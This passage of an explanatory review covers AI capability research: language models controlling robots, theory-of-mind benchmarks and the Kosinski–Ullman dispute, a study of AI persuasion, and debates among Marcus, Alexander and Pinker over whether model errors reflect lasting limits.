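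Speed and cost are separate weaknesses. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) describes an Nvidia test in which Astra controlled a simulated robot without any training on robot data. Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts when it could work through a continuing programming session, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the public leaderboard, but each success cost about $36. When Astra chose movements directly, the cost fell to about $2 and the success rate to 66.3%. Each decision then took almost 19 seconds, while specialised models decide in milliseconds. A robot with that delay could still sort blocks, but it would be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a slipping cup.

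unwire.hk also reports that OpenAI's researchers began the year expecting to build robotics on video models such as Sora, and then found that general models could control robots directly. LeCun's argument would have predicted the reverse. It isn't a clean test of his claim, though, because Astra can process images and is far from a pure text model.

### What goes wrong in the hand

The remaining errors are clearest in tests with a simulated humanoid robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and industrial tasks. The model controls the robot by writing programs, while separate software keeps the robot balanced. The model gets five practice runs at each task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then has ten scored runs with different rooms, lighting and details.

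*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports results for nine models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 runs. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the persistent problem. Every time a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

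Laurente-Ticong adds that in an extra experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile. Any of these models could surely have explained what happens to a dropped dish, but they failed to use that information to choose a suitable grip.

Some of these failures may lie in the software between the model and the robot. Another group, Robocurve, tested whether Astra could stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, with a median of four minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same in both tests, so it was more capable than the first result suggested.

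Tasks that require constant correction are also hard for people to program. Anthropic asked volunteers and Claude to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude's program moved the robot behind the ball but didn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. The volunteers who got that far failed too, although a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded.

### Is physical reasoning improving as fast as coding?

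Scores on different tests can't be compared directly, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) give a rough common measure. A rise from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, as does a rise from 80% to 89%. METR's results can also be expressed as odds, because its logistic curve makes the odds of success on a task of fixed length proportional to *h*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *h* is the 50% time horizon. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, *β* is about 0.86. With that *β*, if the horizon doubles every four months, the odds double every 4/0.86 ≈ 4.6 months.

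| Ability | Period | Change | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2021–2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 2.6 months |
| Software tasks (METR) | since 2024 | Horizon doubles every 4 months | 4.6 months |
| Everyday questions in words (SimpleBench) | September 2024 to November 2025 | 41.7% to 76.4% | 6.5 months |
| Simulated humanoid (GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra) | September to November 2026 | 46.1 to 71.0 points | 7 weeks |

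On these figures, everyday reasoning in words has improved somewhat more slowly than coding, while robot control has recently improved much faster. However, the first and last rows cover short periods of rapid progress, and the last row treats a score that includes partial credit as a success rate. The video tests can't be added to the table because *IntPhys* and *IntPhys 2* have different questions and Physics-IQ doesn't measure a success rate.

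Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, found a similar burst in its own index of many robot benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates the odds that the leading system outscores an older one, π0, on the same benchmark. These odds doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. In November, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

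The five-week figure shouldn't be extrapolated far, because the recent trend consists largely of two releases. The index uses chess-style ratings, in which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, so a ninefold rise in three months is about 380 points. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 of those points within eight days. The humanoid test measured the same two models, so its agreement is weak confirmation.

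Progress in coding doesn't explain the jump either. Playground compared 21 language models and found that better coders were usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher at robot control than its coding results predicted. Playground believes developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but says its public results can't establish the cause. If Playground is right, the models may have made a one-time gain by catching up on a neglected skill, and progress could soon return to its earlier pace.

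The two rates lead to very different forecasts even one year ahead. On one set of real-robot tests, the best language model now fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground projects that this would rise to about nine in ten after another year at the recent pace, but only to about one in four at the two-year pace. Counting failed attempts, each completed task now takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. That is about three minutes per attempt, since nine in ten fail, whereas human operators averaged 36 seconds on RoboDojo's real tasks.

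Among errors with a long published record, losing track of hidden objects has lasted longest. Systems struggled with it on the original *IntPhys* in 2018, and in 2025 most models still performed at about chance on a successor that tests the same principle. By contrast, most of the errors in written answers that Marcus and Davis listed were gone within three years. Trouble with grasping and precise movement has also outlasted those errors, but it may have begun to ease. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months.

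Robots would need much more than better control to change ordinary work. In *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk reporters who attended a large robotics conference in November 2026 describe real gains in benchmark scores and hardware, but they thought general-purpose robots were a long way off. They cite a roboticist's estimate from the year before that completely solving the robot's "brain" would be only about 20% of the way to any real impact. He gave no calculation for that figure, but a forecast of what robots will do in 2040 has to allow for the hardware as well as the model.

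## How well do current systems reason about other minds?

In 2023, GPT-4 matched or beat adults on most tests in a large comparison of written psychological reasoning. Three years earlier, GPT-3 had failed to understand why Jack would not want a second top. Newer models also perform better when researchers alter the questions. But several models have had trouble using what they know about a person's beliefs to predict what the person will do or to choose their own next move.

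### The false-belief test

Much of this research builds on a test for young children. John puts his cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Where will he look?

John will look in the basket, because he doesn't know that the cat has moved. A child who says "the box" has answered from her own knowledge instead of John's. Children usually start to answer correctly at about four.

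Psychologists use a false belief because a true one reveals little. If Mark had left the cat alone, a child could predict where John would look by remembering where the cat was, without considering what John believes. In another version of the test, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what Sam thinks is in it.

A child or a model could still pass by assuming that people in such stories are always mistaken. Careful researchers therefore add true-belief controls. In one, John watches Mark move the cat, so John should look in the box.

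### Kosinski's result and Ullman's altered stories

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a version of GPT-3.5 did about as well on false-belief tasks as nine-year-old children. The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same month. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and altered each in four ways. The model failed all eight versions:

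| Alteration | Right answer | Model's answer, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | Sam thinks it holds popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read the label | Not chocolate | Chocolate, 98% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the box | Basket, 99% |

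(The table shows half of them.) Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is 99%, but it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

One of Ullman's results shows that the model was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. After the story with the transparent bag, he asked what Sam loves eating, and the model correctly favoured popcorn. In an earlier version of his paper, the model had answered wrongly because the prompt accidentally contained a double space.

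Kosinski then made his test much stricter in a revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written the false-belief stories for his 40 tasks in 2021. Kosinski kept these tasks but modified them and added controls. Each task now had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and versions of all four with the places or contents swapped. After each story, the model had to complete one sentence about the facts and another about the character's belief. It solved a task only if it got all 16 completions right.

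The same version of GPT-3.5 had solved 90% of the original tasks. Its score fell to 60% after the stories were revised in response to reviewers, and to 20% when the controls were added. GPT-4, tested in June 2023, fell only from 95% to 75%. Ullman had been right about the older model, but GPT-4 passed most of a test that included alterations like his.

The scoring rule may explain part of the older model's fall. A model that gets each completion right 90% of the time, independently, would solve 66% of tasks with four completions but only 19% of tasks with 16. The strict rule also makes GPT-4's score more impressive, since solving 75% of tasks would require getting about 98% of completions right if errors were independent. Kosinski compared the 75% with the average for six-year-olds in a review of 178 studies, but researchers usually mark children less strictly.

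Kosinski also objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the story about the transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the second objection by changing the story a little at a time. They found that models often did poorly because they failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. This looks like a gap in everyday knowledge about objects and seeing at least as much as a gap in knowledge about beliefs. But it can't explain why GPT-3.5 predicted that Sam would believe a label she couldn't read.

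### Models and adults on the same tests

Comparisons with children's scores from earlier studies don't show how adults would do on the same questions. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to 250 people, about 50 of whom took each test. They also gave each test 15 times to each of three models, in separate chats. They wrote new questions for the four tests that were already public, in case the models had memorised the old ones.

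| Test | What it requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predicting where someone will look | Same as people | Same | Same |
| Irony | Recognising that a remark is ironic | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Understanding an indirect request | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Explaining bluffs, misdirection and the like | Better | Same | Worse |
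| Faux pas | Seeing that a speaker gave offence unknowingly | Worse | Worse | Better |

People and models all scored close to perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4's lead on irony and hinting was barely statistically significant. The last row is odd because the model that did worst on most of the other tests outscored people, while the model that did best on them did not.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to tell what Lisa knew, which is literally true.

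Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every such question right. It could draw the conclusion but had not committed to it. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it to be cautious about unsupported statements.

LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, got nearly perfect results on the original test, but a model could get full marks by always assuming that the speaker didn't know, because "No" was the right answer to every key question. Strachan and colleagues then gave the models and 900 more people new versions of the stories, including some that implied that the speaker did know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit the new versions. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same whether the story implied that the speaker knew or gave no clue either way.

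As Ullman had found, the GPT models did poorly on stories altered in his way, but a group of 757 people also failed on half of them. Ullman had assumed that these changes would not matter to anyone who understands other minds. Some people may have read too quickly or recognised a familiar story and given its usual answer. Whatever the reason, a model's failure on an altered story is hard to interpret unless people have answered the same story.

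### Stating a belief and using it

People mostly think about beliefs in order to do something with them, such as predicting what someone will do. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote short everyday stories to test this separately. Here is an invented story of the same kind. A sealed carton of milk has gone sour, and Omar takes it from a supermarket shelf. A model answers three questions with two options each:

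- Does Omar know that the milk is sour?
- Will he pay for it or complain to the staff?
- If he pays for it, is that reasonable?

The correct answers are "no," "pay," and "yes." The second and third follow from the first with a little common sense. Gu and colleagues found a "jarring gap" in the leading models of the time, which were much better at stating what a character knew than at using that information.

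*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports detailed scores for three smaller open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Its average score of 51.5% does not show this gap between the knowledge questions and the other two types.

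Guessing would have given 50%, so the low scores point to a systematic mistake. Another model, GPT-oss-20B, got only 3.1% on the questions about reasonableness. A model would give answers like these if it judged Omar by what the reader knows, because buying sour milk *is* unreasonable for someone who knows that it is sour.

Saxena and colleagues closed much of the gap by helping the models. Reminding Llama of the character's state of mind raised its score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it a solved question from the same family of stories raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its score on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. Llama seems to have had much of the knowledge it needed but to have applied it unreliably, though the help may also have taught it something new. All three models are far smaller than the leading ones, so these scores don't show how large the gap is in a model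 like GPT-6 Astra.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others correctly, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act well on those predictions. They argue that existing benchmarks measure only the literal kind, while users of AI care about the functional kind. By this standard, even SimpleToM's question about what Omar will do tests only literal theory of mind, because the model predicts what he will do but never has to interact with him.

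Riemer and colleagues tested models on simple games, such as rock, paper, scissors, in which the players' choices together determine what each of them wins. Against a partner who always plays rock, a model shows literal theory of mind if it predicts rock, and functional theory of mind if it then plays paper. They found that models could be good at either one and quite poor at the other. The partners behaved very simply, so a failure to respond to them can't be due to the difficulty of understanding a complicated person. However, it could be due to weak planning, which isn't specifically a failure to understand people.

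GPT-4o's answers about other minds have also been inconsistent. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had a consistent picture of how mental states cause behaviour, even if that picture differed from people's. Its answers were close to human judgements on a simple task, but it failed another task with the same logic. Its predictions of actions also often conflicted with the mental states it inferred from actions. A person would be inconsistent in this way if they expected thirsty people to choose water but did not take choosing water as a sign of thirst. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and, unlike newer models, does not reason step by step before it answers.

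### Altered stories and nested beliefs in newer models

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude, and found that reasoning models were consistently less affected by changes to the wording or the story. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles, because newer models may have seen his originals in training. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched on and off, which makes it easier to tell whether the reasoning itself helps.

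De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have not acquired a new way of thinking about minds. They cite research which found that training by reward mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. If that is right, further training of this kind should make errors on familiar types of story rarer but may not help with problems the underlying model never solves. Whether or not it is right, the gain is real for someone who only cares whether the model answers correctly.

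Beliefs about beliefs are harder to reason about than simple beliefs. Suppose Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box while John secretly watches through the window. Mark doesn't know that John saw him, so the correct answer to "Where does Mark think John will look?" is the basket, even though John will look in the box. Each additional person adds another level of belief to track.

According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, large models such as GPT-4 passed the classic two-level test but sometimes failed reworded or altered versions. Saxena and colleagues used Hi-ToM, a benchmark with more levels and 15 possible answers to each question, so guessing would score about 7%. The three small models they tested scored between 33% and 41% without help, and solved examples raised the best score to about 61%.

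In June 2026, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, reported 100% on Hi-ToM for GPT-5.4 and for Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used a procedure that works through the people in the question one at a time. In simplified form, the procedure for the cat story would be:

1. Start with everything that Mark knows, which leaves out John at the window.
2. From this, keep only what Mark would expect John to know, which is that John put the cat in the basket.
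3. Ask where the cat is in the version that remains.

The last question is only about where something is and involves no beliefs. The same steps work for any number of levels. The procedure specifies how the model should divide up the problem, so the perfect score reflects both the model and the procedure. The score also depends on the story stating who saw what, which people are seldom told in real life.

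Small models still have difficulty with beliefs that change over time. On DynToM, a benchmark about how a person's state of mind changes across several scenes, the three models in Saxena and colleagues' study scored between 13% and 36% without help. Questions have seven or eight options, so the lowest score is no better than guessing. The best score with any kind of help was about 40%.

Live interaction combines all of these demands, because beliefs change during the conversation and nobody lists who knows what. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a test in which models play roles and express their thoughts before each remark. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false beliefs. Researchers have also begun to test agents that have to act on their understanding of others, such as in *EnactToM* (2026). A good result on such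 a test would be a better basis for forecasting how an AI colleague will behave than another perfect score on a story-based test.

### Persuasion

AI systems are already very good at one social task, changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study first appeared in June 2026 and comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

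In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further their ratings moved towards the proposal than those of people who chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
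|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) | 12.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

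The AI's lead in persuasion seems to have come from volume rather than from working out what the other person believed and wanted. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups and conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well.

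The human persuaders' results also suggest that insight into the other person did not help much in this task. In 71% of their conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. An AI could therefore win by giving everyone a long list of reasons, because some of them will suit almost anyone.

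This doesn't show that the AI lacked insight, since even at human speed it did as well as the coached debaters, the strongest human group in the study. People felt better understood by the unrestricted AI than by the restricted one, but if longer replies are enough to produce that feeling, the feeling is poor evidence of understanding. A more direct test would be to have the AI write arguments for particular people, give some of those arguments to a different person, and see whether each worked better on the person it was written for.

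The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues asked again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Human-like errors and other routes to the right answer

If a model made the same mistakes as people on the same questions, that would be some evidence that it solves the problems in a similar way, though a model trained on human writing could also reproduce people's mistakes by imitation. The false-belief test is hard for people partly because they have to set aside what they know themselves. Strachan and colleagues point out that a language model may not face this difficulty, since it has no view of its own from inside the scene. If so, a perfect score requires less of a model than of a child.

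On SimpleToM, Llama predicted what characters like Omar would do from the facts rather than from what they knew. A three-year-old who says that John will look in the box makes a similar error. But Llama made it even though it almost always stated correctly what the characters knew. Someone who judged Llama by how children develop would assume from those correct answers that it could also predict the characters' behaviour.

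A system can get a high score in several ways without thinking about minds as people do. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as those who study animals try to do. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes one method. Researchers measure how strongly the words of a story alone favour each answer, then check whether what the character knows explains anything more about people's answers. If the words alone explained people's answers, people too could in principle learn theory of mind from exposure to language, and the simpler explanation would count no more against the models than against people.

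Ullman and Kosinski disagree about what success would mean. Kosinski thinks a machine that behaves as if it understood minds may, for practical purposes, be indistinguishable from one that does. Ullman replied in 2023 that one could accept the tests as valid for children and still doubt a machine that passed them, because people judge a mind by how it works as well as by the answers it produces. They disagree less about the results. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) accept that models can succeed on tests designed for people.

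For forecasting what AI will be able to do, whether a model's method keeps working when the situation changes matters more than whether the method is human. LLaMA2-70B got nearly full marks by always answering "she didn't know", but this stopped working when a story implied that the speaker did know. The procedure for nested beliefs also differs from how most people think, but it should work for any story that states who saw what.

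## When does an error show a lasting limit?

A small model's mistake about Omar, who buys sour milk without knowing it, could disappear in a larger model or recur in every model built the same way. The mistake looks the same in both cases, so a forecaster needs other evidence to tell a lasting limit from a temporary one.

### The argument from errors

The case for a lasting limit can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

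1. Models built by a certain method keep making errors of one class as they grow.
2. A feature of the method causes these errors.
3. Scaling does not remove that feature.
4. Therefore, scaling this method will not remove the errors.

The argument for a lasting limit depends mainly on its premises about what causes the errors. If those premises are true, the conclusion follows even if nobody has compared models of different sizes. If we know only that the errors have lasted so far, we can only extrapolate that they will continue, which has the same weakness as extrapolating from rising benchmark scores. The conclusion also covers only one method, and another method might remove the errors next year.

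At least one known limit fits the whole argument. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next piece of a word. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites a mathematical result that a transformer cannot solve, in a single pass, many problems in which each step depends on the one before. For example, someone might hide a ball under one of five cups, list a long series of swaps, and ask where the ball ends up. A transformer with more layers could handle a longer list, but some lists would still be too long.

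Developers got around this limit without replacing the transformer. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, it gets another pass through its layers for each new piece of text. A prediction that transformers would never solve such problems in one pass would have been correct, but of little use for forecasting what AI could do a few years later.

### Marcus and Alexander on world models

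In 2022, Marcus and Alexander disagreed mainly about what caused the errors. Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" in the newer models. He thought they still lacked a cognitive model of the world, meaning an internal picture of what exists and how it changes, so they would keep failing on unfamiliar cases.

He admitted that the few questions he and Davis had been able to ask could give them only "a pretty good hunch". The larger problem is that he inferred the missing world model from the errors. If the errors are the only evidence that the world model is missing, its absence gives no further reason to expect them to continue.

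Alexander replied that the models might be too small. He put GPT-2 at about one billion parameters, GPT-3 at about 100 billion and the human brain at 100 trillion, though he called the last figure irresponsible because brains and neural networks don't correspond neatly. GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better than GPT-2 but was still 1,000 times smaller than a brain by these estimates, so he didn't see how its failures could rule out success at the size of a brain. He also argued that the roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans were enough for the brain to grow but probably not for a fundamentally new design to evolve.

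This makes it plausible that size matters a great deal, but not that size alone is enough for a language model. A chimpanzee's brain already learns from sight, touch and action, so evolution was enlarging something very different from GPT-3. Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on whether world-modelling comes from scaling up simpler pattern recognition.

He also pointed to human errors. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When he asked what colour the bears there were, one man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. Luria took such answers as a sign that people build logical reasoning out of simpler abilities, with help from their culture. But the man may have followed the logic and refused to vouch for something he had only heard.

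Marcus objected that human weaknesses are a poor standard for AI. People are bad at arithmetic, but building a machine that is also bad at it wouldn't demonstrate artificial general intelligence. This is a fair point about what AI should aim for, but it doesn't answer Alexander's point about evidence, which is that someone with a world model can still make a ridiculous mistake.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for a task that even a "GPT-10" would fail if developers added no new ideas. Marcus proposed reading whole novels, watching whole films, answering subtle questions about the characters' motives, and telling people when to laugh. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a model that was just a bigger GPT-3 could do this. He therefore named an ability in advance, but developers may never test such a model, because they have been adding new training methods and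 tools all along.

### A bet that both men expected Marcus to win

Marcus also offered to bet Alexander that if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and more data, he and Davis would need only a day with it to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed, and Marcus later called it a "sucker bet".

Marcus and Davis could win the bet whether a model had stopped improving or become six times as reliable, so a win wouldn't show which had happened. Suppose they could ask 200 questions in a day. They would find about 60 failures if the model failed 30% of the questions, and about ten if it failed 5%. Even at a failure rate of 1%, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. Skilled critics would do better than these figures suggest, because they can use each failure to find the next.

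One of Alexander's counter-proposals was more informative because it depended on how often a model fails. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. Marcus complained that "based on deep learning" could include a system in which deep learning was only one of a dozen mechanisms. If so, Alexander could win the bet without showing that scaling had removed the errors.

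### Pinker and Aaronson on mechanisms and quantities

The same month, the psychologist Steven Pinker debated Aaronson in an exchange that Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker distinguished the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI.

For the question about people, Marcus counted GPT-3's blunders as one kind of evidence among several. GPT-3 had also trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children become fairly good at language after three years. He thought it was fair to find new questions for each new model, because scientists testing a hypothesis keep devising sharper tests. This is a good defence of Marcus as a psychologist, but it helps a forecaster less because, as Pinker noted of aeroplanes, a machine can match or surpass a natural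 system while working differently.

Pinker argued that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that achieve particular goals in particular surroundings. In his view, treating it as a quantity that a system can simply have more of confuses a measurement with an explanation. Horsepower is a meaningful number, but it doesn't explain how a car moves. The same could be true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which could rise steadily without showing that a mechanism is missing.

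GPT-3 worked by extending text, while people use language to express and recognise intentions. Pinker thought this difference explained why nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except as a demonstration. People now use language models for both, so the limit did not last nearly as long as his explanation implied. In the meantime, however, developers had trained the models to follow instructions as well as making them larger.

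Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, but argued that a simulated Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would count as superintelligent by almost anyone's standard. Pinker replied that speed helps little in a search that grows exponentially. If each added element doubles the number of possible theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets a scientist search theories with only about ten more elements. Aaronson answered that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding promising theories. Neither argument shows whether enlarging a language model would produce that talent.

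Aaronson expected it to be much clearer by 2030 whether these models could represent the outside world, reject absurd premises or produce original proofs. AI has since begun to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. He also noticed that Marcus and Alexander's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric. They differed most on whether AGI would need symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on facts and rules. Marcus put the probability at 80% and Alexander at 34%.

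### What separates a limit from a delay

The exchanges suggest four signs that an error reflects a limit of the method:

- The error survives in altered items, so it doesn't depend on one wording or one unlucky attempt.
- Scores stay flat across several generations of models.
- Researchers have demonstrated the mechanism, and can use it to predict which new questions will cause failures.
- People succeed with the same information and under comparable conditions.

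A demonstrated mechanism for an error is the strongest sign of a lasting limit, because it gives a reason to expect larger models to fail too. The other signs can all mislead. For example, people failed half of Ullman's altered stories, so a model's failure on them was weaker evidence than it first seemed.

Any comparison with people also needs a realistic idea of how well people do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that researchers scrutinise the machine's performance but seldom the human standard.

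### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can work out, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machine errors. Babies, for example, drop their toys, but they also stare longer at an object that floats without support. This suggests that they know something about gravity and may drop things partly because they can't control their hands well.

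Removing an obstacle can also confirm a limit. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

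- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a neural network call it a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it looked doglike to people too.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Networks labelled some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". People who also had to choose from the network's list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
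- **Fit the task to each.** People's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture collapses below a certain patch size, whereas networks seemed to decline gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches for people, though. With patches chosen for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

One failure remained after these adjustments. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at about chance. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Ducklings and pigeons can learn similar distinctions. Firestone concluded that the difference between people and networks was deep, but only for networks of this design. He mentions that another team had already found an architectural solution, though an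 inefficient one.

Millière and Rathkopf make a similar case about language models. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. The form of the question can also hide an ability. Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask them which sentence is better.

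A test of analogies with altered items shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. Models did as well as people on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as code execution.

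A defender could excuse any failure this way, so an excuse should count only if someone tests it. If the model solves the rearranged puzzles once it has a counting tool, its weakness was counting. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely. The result affects forecasts because developers can often supply a tool quickly, but a missing ability might take years of research.

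### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models get larger, a pattern known as inverse scaling. If scaling merely failed to remove an error, one might expect scores to stay flat. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat popular misconceptions. To find more cases, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest with a $250,000 prize pool (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). It received more than 80 entries, and 11 tasks won prizes.

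A still larger model then reversed most of these declines. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM on the 11 tasks. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation, which is that each task contains a distracting second task. One of the contest's tasks tells the model to treat 998+109 as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1. A small model can't add and guesses, a medium-sized one adds, and a large enough one might follow the instruction. If there are two possible answers, *d* is the chance that the model can do the distracting task, and *s* is the chance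 that it then sets the distraction aside, its accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − *d*)/2 + *ds*

With invented values, a small model (*d* = 0.1, *s* = 0) scores 45%, a medium one (*d* = 0.9, *s* = 0.1) scores 14%, and a large one (*d* = 1, *s* = 0.9) scores 90%. A forecaster who saw only the small and medium models' scores would predict that the next model would do even worse.

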